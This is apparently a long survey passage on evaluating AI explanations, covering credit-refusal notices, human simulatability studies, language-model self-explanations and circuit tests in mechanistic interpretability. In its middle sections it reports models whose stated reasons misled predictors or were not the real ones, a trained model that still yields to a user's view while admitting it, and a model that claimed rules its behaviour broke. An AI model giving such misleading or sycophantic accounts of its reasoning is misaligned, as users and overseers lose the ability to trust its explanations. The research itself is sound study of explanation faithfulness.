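Shanklin and colleagues try out their view on a real use. Lenders in the United States who refuse someone credit must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". (How much detail the law demands is a separate matter.) Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a complex model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It has three steps:

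1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history.
2. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, using Shapley values.
3. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The bank's researchers presented this as a way to produce notices. Shanklin and colleagues show that it is equivalent to picking the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so using it means implicitly choosing a measure. They then examine two parts of that choice, the reference profile and the treatment of interacting factors.

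They think the setting justifies a reference profile close to the approval line. The notice explains why the lender refused the application, so the contrast should be with approval. The notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and comparison with an applicant who only just qualified shows this better than comparison with an ideal one. The official interpretation lists comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its worked illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

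This choice can settle a disagreement between measures. In the loan table, the approved combination closest to the line is the one with only a short credit history, which scores 0.30. If we use it as the reference, the reference applicant also has a short credit history, so removing that feature changes nothing and its comprehensiveness falls from 0.20 to 0. The comprehensiveness of low income stays at 0.05. The sufficiency of low income improves from 0.25 to 0.05, while that of short credit history stays at 0.60. Low income is now the better single reason on both measures.

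The legal support is a little weaker than the other two reasons, though, because the official interpretation also allows comparing the applicant with the average of *all* applicants, which may be far from the approval line.

How an explanation should treat interactions between factors remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant scored on the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for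 credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone doesn't work when either of two factors is enough for a penalty. With the original reference, this method puts our loan applicant's short credit history first.

Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. Part of the difficulty may be that the Shapley rankings are based on the score and don't account for the approval line. If the paper's imagined applicant were 3.5 over the line, correcting the credit-use figure alone would be enough for approval, and leaving it off the notice would be a serious omission. If the applicant were 5 over, that wouldn't be enough, but fixing both the missed payments and the enquiries would be, because it would lower the score by 5.5. So the more useful notice depends on how far over the line the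 applicant is.

They also leave the assessment and the aggregation for future work. The setting has so far narrowed one of the choices hidden in the bank's procedure.

### What would count against this view

The most serious challenge is that people may disagree about what faithfulness is. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as accuracy about the model's *reasoning process*. Shanklin and colleagues use a common form that admits only measures based on the model's scores, and they exclude ROAR because it changes the model. This makes it less impressive that all the measures share a standard of accuracy based on scores. The two programs that produce the loan table in different ways would get identical results on all these measures. Someone who insists that a faithful explanation must distinguish between the two programs has a different concept of faithfulness, and choosing better comparisons won't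 satisfy that person.

The disagreements could also be mostly measurement error. The four-feature example and the loan table show that error can't explain all of them, but not how often the measures disagree for real models, or why. If the rankings converged once testers stopped using unfamiliar inputs, "incompletely specified" would correctly describe a problem, but a rare one. The evidence so far weakly suggests that they wouldn't converge. When Picard and colleagues tested an earlier correction meant to make rankings consistent across replacement values, using more methods and more replacements, some of the disagreement remained. A model like Steerling-8B would allow a cleaner test, since removing words from its input doesn't make the input unlike its training data.

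Finally, the view would be of little practical use if real settings rarely favoured one measure over another. A lender could then pick whichever measure made its notices look best and say it suited the context. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish the comparisons, assessment and aggregation they used and explain why they chose them. A lender could still choose a convenient measure, but an auditor could rerun the test with a different reference and see whether the reasons in the notices changed.

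## Testing whether a reader can use the explanation

A refusal notice can be perfectly faithful and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do. Testing interpretability requires readers, but researchers often test without them. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar, includes one participant's complaint that many studies of AI explanations never involve people. Another participant had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating such explanations.

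### Three levels of test

Liao and colleagues describe a widely used 2017 scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that sorts tests by how closely they resemble real use.

In the most realistic tests, real users do a real task. For example, a lender could send refused applicants one of two kinds of notice and count how many in each group later qualify. Such tests are slow and expensive, and their results can be hard to explain. If few people qualify, the notices may have been unclear, or the applicants may have been unable to pay off their debts.

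Even in a realistic test, explanations may not help everyone. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. Their average confidence in their own manual marking was 8.4, while their trust in an AI was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. But one participant performed below par while crediting the explanations, which the paper treats as a strong sign of misplaced trust.

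A cheaper kind of test still uses people but gives them a simpler task. For example, volunteers who have never applied for a loan could read a notice and predict what the model would do with a slightly different application. Liao and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and others in which success on such tasks poorly predicted success on real ones. One reason is that people who take advice from a model need to know when it is likely to be wrong. A doctor who could predict every output of a diagnostic model might still not recognise which outputs were mistakes.

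The easiest tests to run replace people with a formal proxy, such as the explanation's length. There is some evidence for using length. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations, and ones that introduced more separate ideas, made people slower and less satisfied. But length measures the effort of reading an explanation rather than how well the reader understands it. "Low income" is about as short as an explanation for refusing a loan can be, yet an applicant who acted on it by getting a better-paid job would still be refused.

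### Predicting the model's output

Most experiments with people use some version of forward simulation:

1. Readers see some inputs together with the model's outputs, so that they can learn how it behaves.
2. They predict the model's output for new inputs without an explanation.
3. They, or a second group, make the same kind of prediction with one.
4. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's contribution.

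Readers have to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Step 3 can fail to test this because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions, a prose explanation can leak the output. Anyone who reads "the debt was too high to approve" knows the decision without understanding the model.

One way round this is to explain one output and ask about another. Researchers usually call this counterfactual simulation, because the second input is a changed version of the first. (The name isn't fully settled. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), it means that the user has to find a change that would alter the output.)

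In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test how faithful an explanation must be to help people. They showed 200 people recruited online wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size, and a heatmap marked where to look. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct area. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it, and guessing would be right half the time.

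| Heatmap overlap | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive. Accuracy at 70% and 55% was clearly lower than at 100%, but the last step down made no meaningful difference, since people were already close to guessing. So an explanation with a better faithfulness score isn't always more useful.

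Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test trials right, and many of the others stayed near chance. When asked what the AI was using, some people described only the coloured regions, so they may never have looked at the line underneath. Every group had a heatmap, so the study can't show how much any group's heatmaps helped compared with no explanation.

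People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and almost unrelated otherwise. This seems related to the illusion of explanatory depth. It is a problem for evaluating explanations by questionnaire, because the ratings were least informative when the explanations were bad.

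Other studies also find that users' attitudes do not reliably predict their performance. According to *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), earlier work found that people trust a system more when it seems explainable, but that this impression is only modestly related to how well they do the task. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested a method that explains an output by showing similar cases. Users became faster and better at spotting the model's errors, but their trust and satisfaction did not change significantly, so a questionnaire about those attitudes alone would not have shown the improvement.

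### Language models explaining themselves

Language models can explain their answers in prose, either by writing out their reasoning before answering (often called chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read, but neither is guaranteed to be faithful to how the model produced the answer.

Many earlier tests planted a cue in the question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model admitted to following it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, worry that such tests will stop working as models become harder to mislead. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Their measure is normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

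NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, then NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The same six-point gain from 50% would give only 0.12. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanation misled people. When the starting accuracy is very high, small changes in accuracy cause large changes in NSG. For example, a drop from 98% to 97% gives −0.5.

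Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or whether a car should swerve. For each question they looked for a similar one already in the dataset, usually about a person whose profile differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer.

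Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. NSG also varied by subject, from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

Some of the remaining error arose because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew a model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were about 36% and 35%, so inconsistency probably doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

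Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the clearest case, a trolley problem, a car kills four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 went straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

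When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often highly misleading if education or occupation had changed, but a change in sex, race or age made almost no difference. These results don't fit very well with the idea that models hide their socially awkward reasons. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

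### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family:

| Family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's | Difference (points) |
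| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from models having seen their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning before answering, had an advantage too.

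The middle column seems at least as important. The substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was the kind of thing any capable model would say in defence of that answer. Only a small part was specific to the model that gave the answer.

### People compared with model predictors

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both models and people. In the human part, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They then predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

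Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time.

Hong and Roth use one participant's comment to illustrate how a persuasive explanation that doesn't determine the answer to the follow-up question can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred from this how it would judge police officers.

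The results also depended on how the follow-up differed from the original:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds some context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes "all" to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
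| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Each row rests on 100 questions, so the differences amount to a handful of answers.

The model judges seemed to benefit far more. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, but the evidence for people is thin, and a gain for model judges is not a reliable sign of a gain for human readers.

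In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared kinds of explanation, using three small models that answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini was the predictor. The figures are the gains in exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning written before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
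| The most important sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written afterwards | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The top attribution result, reworded fluently by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency evidently added little. Written reasoning did best by a wide margin, although the earlier study had found no advantage for it. This may be partly because reasoning about a passage contains facts that help with the next question about it. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", so the predictor correctly expected the model to decline a question about when the office was founded. Reasoning from one model also helped to predict the others. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other two models.

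Another weakness of model predictors is that they may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave some predictors only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. The model under study had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets the predictors scored above 70%, apparently by doing the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the model. Adding explanations changed little. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods had identical average scores, although one's explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as pointing towards "dentist" and the other's listed only words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as pointing away from it.

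Poché and colleagues show that renaming the labels "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, an obvious remedy, rewards explanations that leak the real names. In their tests, a worthless explanation consisting of the class's real name beat every genuine method they tried. They recommend including a baseline of this kind in such tests, along with extra cases that the model gets wrong. Without the extra errors, a predictor can score well by knowing the subject and learning nothing about the model.

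### Choosing the counterfactuals

The invented loan model shows how much the choice of follow-up questions can matter. Suppose one reader knows only that the model refused our applicant and so guesses that it refuses everyone. A second reader adds the Shapley values of the unfavourable features on each form to the base score of 0.10.

| Forms used in the test | Guessing "refuse" | Adding Shapley values | NSG |
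| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven other forms | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0 |
| The six that differ in one or two features | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | −1 |
| The three that differ in one feature | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Undefined |

The same explanation is useless, harmful or impossible to score, depending on which forms the tester picks. The rule "refuse if income is low or debt is high" scores 1 in each of the first two rows.

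Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the quality of the counterfactuals. Changing one feature at a time misses interactions, while random edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically inconsistent patient. If a counterfactual question is too far from the original, predictors need information that no explanation of the original answer would contain. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether it would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a predictor has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. Using similar cases from real data avoids much of this but limits the test to subjects for which such data exist.

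A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of question and got a much less encouraging result. It looked for surprising behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, and an AI investigator then edited each prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short function called randomNum(max, min) does in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

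Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger and newer Qwen3.5-397B, to explain behaviour of this kind. Five other models of very different strength then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None predicted better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

They suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because yes-or-no decisions about structured profiles are quite unlike odd mistakes on open-ended prompts. This seems plausible. If most of the earlier gain came from reasons any capable model would give, it should shrink for behaviour the investigators selected because it was surprising.

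### Rewarding explanations that predict

If explanations are better when they help a reader predict a model's answers, developers could train models to produce such explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's written reasoning when it helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the changed question omits it. If the reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer, and training uses the rewritten version.

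This works well for planted cues. A score that measures both detection of real influence and avoidance of false alarms rose by about 35 points. On one set of logic problems, the second model detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In a typical case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that most people would call it wrong, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still gives in to the user, as the training aims only to make it admit this.

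The method generalised only to a limited extent. For cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour. On ordinary follow-up questions without cues, prediction improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, since a predictor that never saw the reasoning improved as well.

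Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of their investigations. These models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Training can also bring the behaviour into line with the explanation. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) started with a model that claimed to refuse requests for discriminatory content but agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training the model's stated rules to fit its behaviour raised another model's success in predicting its refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to fit the rules reduced the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both are useful, but a high simulatability score alone doesn't show whether training changed the explanation or the behaviour.

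### Were the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation can help people predict a model without giving the reasons that produced its answer. Karvonen and colleagues report a case in which Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

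If a test had replaced the other shows but kept the order the same, "it picks the big hit" might have predicted the model's choices perfectly. Successful prediction therefore supports a stated reason only against the rival reasons that the counterfactuals could have exposed. Swapping the genders in the trolley case is informative because "it never takes active measures" and "it spares the women" predict the same choice in the original version but different choices after the swap. To find out whether a stated reason actually drove the choice, a tester should first list the likely rivals, then look for cases in which they and the stated reason predict different answers.

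Failure is also ambiguous. The explanation might give a false reason, the model might be inconsistent, or the reader might not know how to apply a good explanation, as seems to have happened to many of the people given correct heatmaps.

It is also unclear whether models have any special access to their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical data about one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. They note that a third group, using planted cues, found an advantage with the same two models, and they are uncertain why the results differ.

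Even a perfect score on a prediction test would not show that a reader understands how the model works. Of Baer and colleagues' 23 most accurate participants with correct heatmaps, 9 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using and 2 reported none. Some may have had trouble putting the pattern into words, but others may have learned to predict the AI without a correct idea of how it worked. This might not matter to a loan applicant, who mostly needs to be able to predict the decision. It matters to someone who wants to know how the model computed the score, because no prediction test can distinguish a program that looks up the loan scores from one that calculates them.

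## Testing explanations of a network's inner workings

Someone has to inspect a program's inner workings to find out whether it looks up the loan scores or calculates them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer.

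Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, aims for the second kind of explanation. Its explanations mostly describe features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something, such as a colour. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour.

### Ablation and patching

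The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons called an MLP. In the task studied, called indirect object identification, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the remaining name to the output.

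To test such a claim, researchers change the internal values of some parts and let the rest of the network run as usual. In ablation, they replace a part's values with something uninformative, such as zero or an average. In patching, they insert the values the part had on a different input. For example, they might run the sentence about Mary and John but give one head its values from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model then stops preferring "Mary", the head was probably carrying information about which name to output.

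This shows that a part matters, but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the problem with one in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers. The disruption is partly due to the shock to other regions. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part is supposed to do and deriving predictions that don't follow from other accounts of the part. Wang and colleagues did something like this for the name movers. They calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

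### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues also introduced three measures that are still in use. Let F be the average lead of the correct name over the wrong one in the model's raw scores. F(M) is the lead for the whole model, and F(C) is the lead for the circuit C, which they get by ablating the heads outside it. The tests go as follows:

1. *Faithfulness.* Ablate everything outside the circuit. The difference |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
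2. *Circuit completeness.* Choose some parts K of the circuit and remove them from both the circuit and the whole model. The difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every choice of K.
3. *Minimality.* For each part v of the circuit, look for other parts K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a big difference. That is, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for at least one K.

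The second test is needed because some parts of a network can act as backups for others. Suppose a network has four parts. D detects the repeated name, and N outputs the other name. B does the same job as N, but only when N isn't working. X does nothing relevant. The lead is 10 when D and N are working, 9 when D is working and B replaces N, and 0 otherwise.

A researcher proposes the circuit {D, N}. With B and X ablated, the lead is still 10, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The completeness test gives these results:

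| Parts removed (K) | Lead with the rest of the circuit | Lead with the rest of the network | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| D and N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup shows up only in the third row. If the researcher adds B to the circuit, all the differences become zero. Removing B alone from the larger circuit changes nothing, so a minimality test limited to single removals would reject it. But once N is gone, removing B reduces the lead from 9 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. X doesn't belong because it makes no difference in any combination.

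*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a shorter completeness test, which ablates the whole circuit and checks that the model then does as badly as it would with everything ablated. The last row of the example shows this test, and the incomplete circuit passes it. The test catches a backup that can work without the circuit, but it misses B because B needs D, which is ablated with the rest of the circuit.

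*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses such cases as logic gates. If either of two parts is enough (an OR gate), a circuit with only one of them can be faithful but is incomplete. If both are necessary (an AND gate), the short test can't detect that one is missing from the circuit, because removing the other does as much damage as removing both. The faithfulness test would detect it, since the circuit wouldn't work.

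### Results for GPT-2

The lead was 3.56 for all of GPT-2 small and 3.10 for the 26-head circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Eight of the 26 heads are backups. Wang and colleagues found them after ablating all three name movers and seeing, to their surprise, that the lead fell by only 5%.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all for completeness. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave only small differences. But when the researchers built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original lead. They couldn't interpret most of these subsets. Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, with an effect of about 1% of the original lead.

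A simpler circuit without the backups had a lead within 0.1 of the model's, so it beat the full circuit when judged on faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole classes was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Backups are hard to find because they do little until something fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model can be identical for an idle backup and an irrelevant part, like B and X above. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main heads are gone. It separated GPT-2's known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Adding the heads it found to a circuit without backups roughly halved the circuit's incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.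 However, the analyst has to know the main heads already.

### The choice of replacement values

Replacing a head's output with zero is arbitrary. If the output always lies between 49 and 51, and only the variation carries information, setting it to zero removes much more than that information. Wang and colleagues instead used each head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head is outputting but preserves the fact that it is outputting a name. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed less information, because one name appears twice in each of them.

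The choice of replacement values can decide the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by replacing values with those from an altered prompt. When the test used averages instead, circuits for a code-documentation task scored 0.00 in two models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs, but not in any model when they were averages. When the values were replaced with zeros, the advantage reversed in two models.

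An explanation can also score well for reasons other than being correct. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a set of heads that preserved a model's accuracy well when all the other heads were set to zero. But removing that set did much less damage than removing a rival circuit. The high score may have come from redundancy, or from zeroing heads that had been interfering.

Ablation methods sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, with 100% accuracy, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values chosen for each input. Such agreement is better evidence than a high score from one method.

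Causal scrubbing, a stricter test than averaging, takes its replacement values from other inputs that the explanation treats as interchangeable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used averages for its unusually fine-grained circuits, after early results suggested that even one of the conditions for causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. It describes the circuits as "by no means maximally faithful".

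### Benchmark results

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, criticizes researchers for often defining circuit faithfulness ad hoc. It splits faithfulness into two measures, one for how well a circuit performs the task and one for how closely it matches the full model. The two can conflict because some parts of a model lower the score of the right answer. GPT-2, for example, has heads that lower the score of the correct name, and a circuit without them might recover 120% of the model's lead for that name over the wrong one. That circuit would do better on the first measure than one that recovers 100%, but worse on the second. *MIB* combines results from circuits of many sizes so that no method benefits from a convenient choice of size.

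*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches to finding circuits worked particularly well in a competition based on this benchmark. One combined several methods, and the other filtered out parts whose contributions were unstable.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a circuit is specific to its task, which the three original measures don't cover. The study used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, from addition to general-knowledge questions. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of the same task. With one discovery method, a median of 89% of the parts important for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other discovery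 method, the difference was 5.4 points.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the task's circuit. The two discovery methods also found rather different circuits for the same task, and it isn't clear how to choose between them. These results held whether Li and Subramani ablated with zeros or averages. They make it doubtful that a faithful circuit for a task such as addition always explains much about that task in particular.

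### What the share of behaviour recovered leaves out

A circuit that recovers 100% of a model's lead can still give different answers from the model, because the measure compares averages. Suppose the model's lead is 3 on every sentence. If the circuit's lead is 4 on 80% of sentences and −1 on the rest, its average is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3, so it scores 100% even though it ranks the wrong name higher in a fifth of cases.

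Averages also cover only the inputs in the test. Wang and colleagues generated their test inputs from 15 templates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits from one version of the task and tested them on others. For one GPT-2 circuit, changing the order of the names lowered the faithfulness score from an already low 0.12 to −0.25. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this problem. For a mechanism observed on one input, it proves bounds that hold for every input within a limited distance of that input. The method works for pretrained transformers.

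The 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit leave 13% of the lead unrecovered, and they recover the other 87% with the help of a large part of the network that nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the remainder much more strictly. Instead of replacing unexplained parts with averages, they assume that those parts do as much harm as they possibly could. They judge an explanation by what it allows someone to prove about the model:

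1. Reverse-engineer the model.
2. Use the explanation to write a program that calculates a minimum accuracy without trying every input. Prove that this minimum can never exceed the true accuracy.
3. Run the program on the model. The amount of computation approximates the length of the proof, and the result is the proved bound.

A better explanation should permit a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. Both measures are needed because running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy without explaining anything, and an empty proof is as short as possible but proves only that the accuracy is at least zero.

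Their 151 models each read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The explanation is that the models pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copy what they attend to. Three of the 102 kinds of proof they tried did as follows, on average:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
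| Use some of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use all of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because, for these models, checking simpler inputs is enough. To show that a model is right about 7, 50, 12, 31, the proof only has to check inputs that contain the largest number (50), the last number (31) and at most one of the others. Any input on which a proof can't show the model is right counts as an error, so rare inputs can't be hidden in an average.

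Among short proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose attention more closely fitted the simplified description. This supports using the bound to measure faithfulness. But the bottom row shows that the shortest of the three proofs could guarantee only 70% accuracy, even though the models were almost perfect.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately. Each error was small, but since they didn't know how the errors combined, they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made it useless. A deep network would have many more steps where this could happen.

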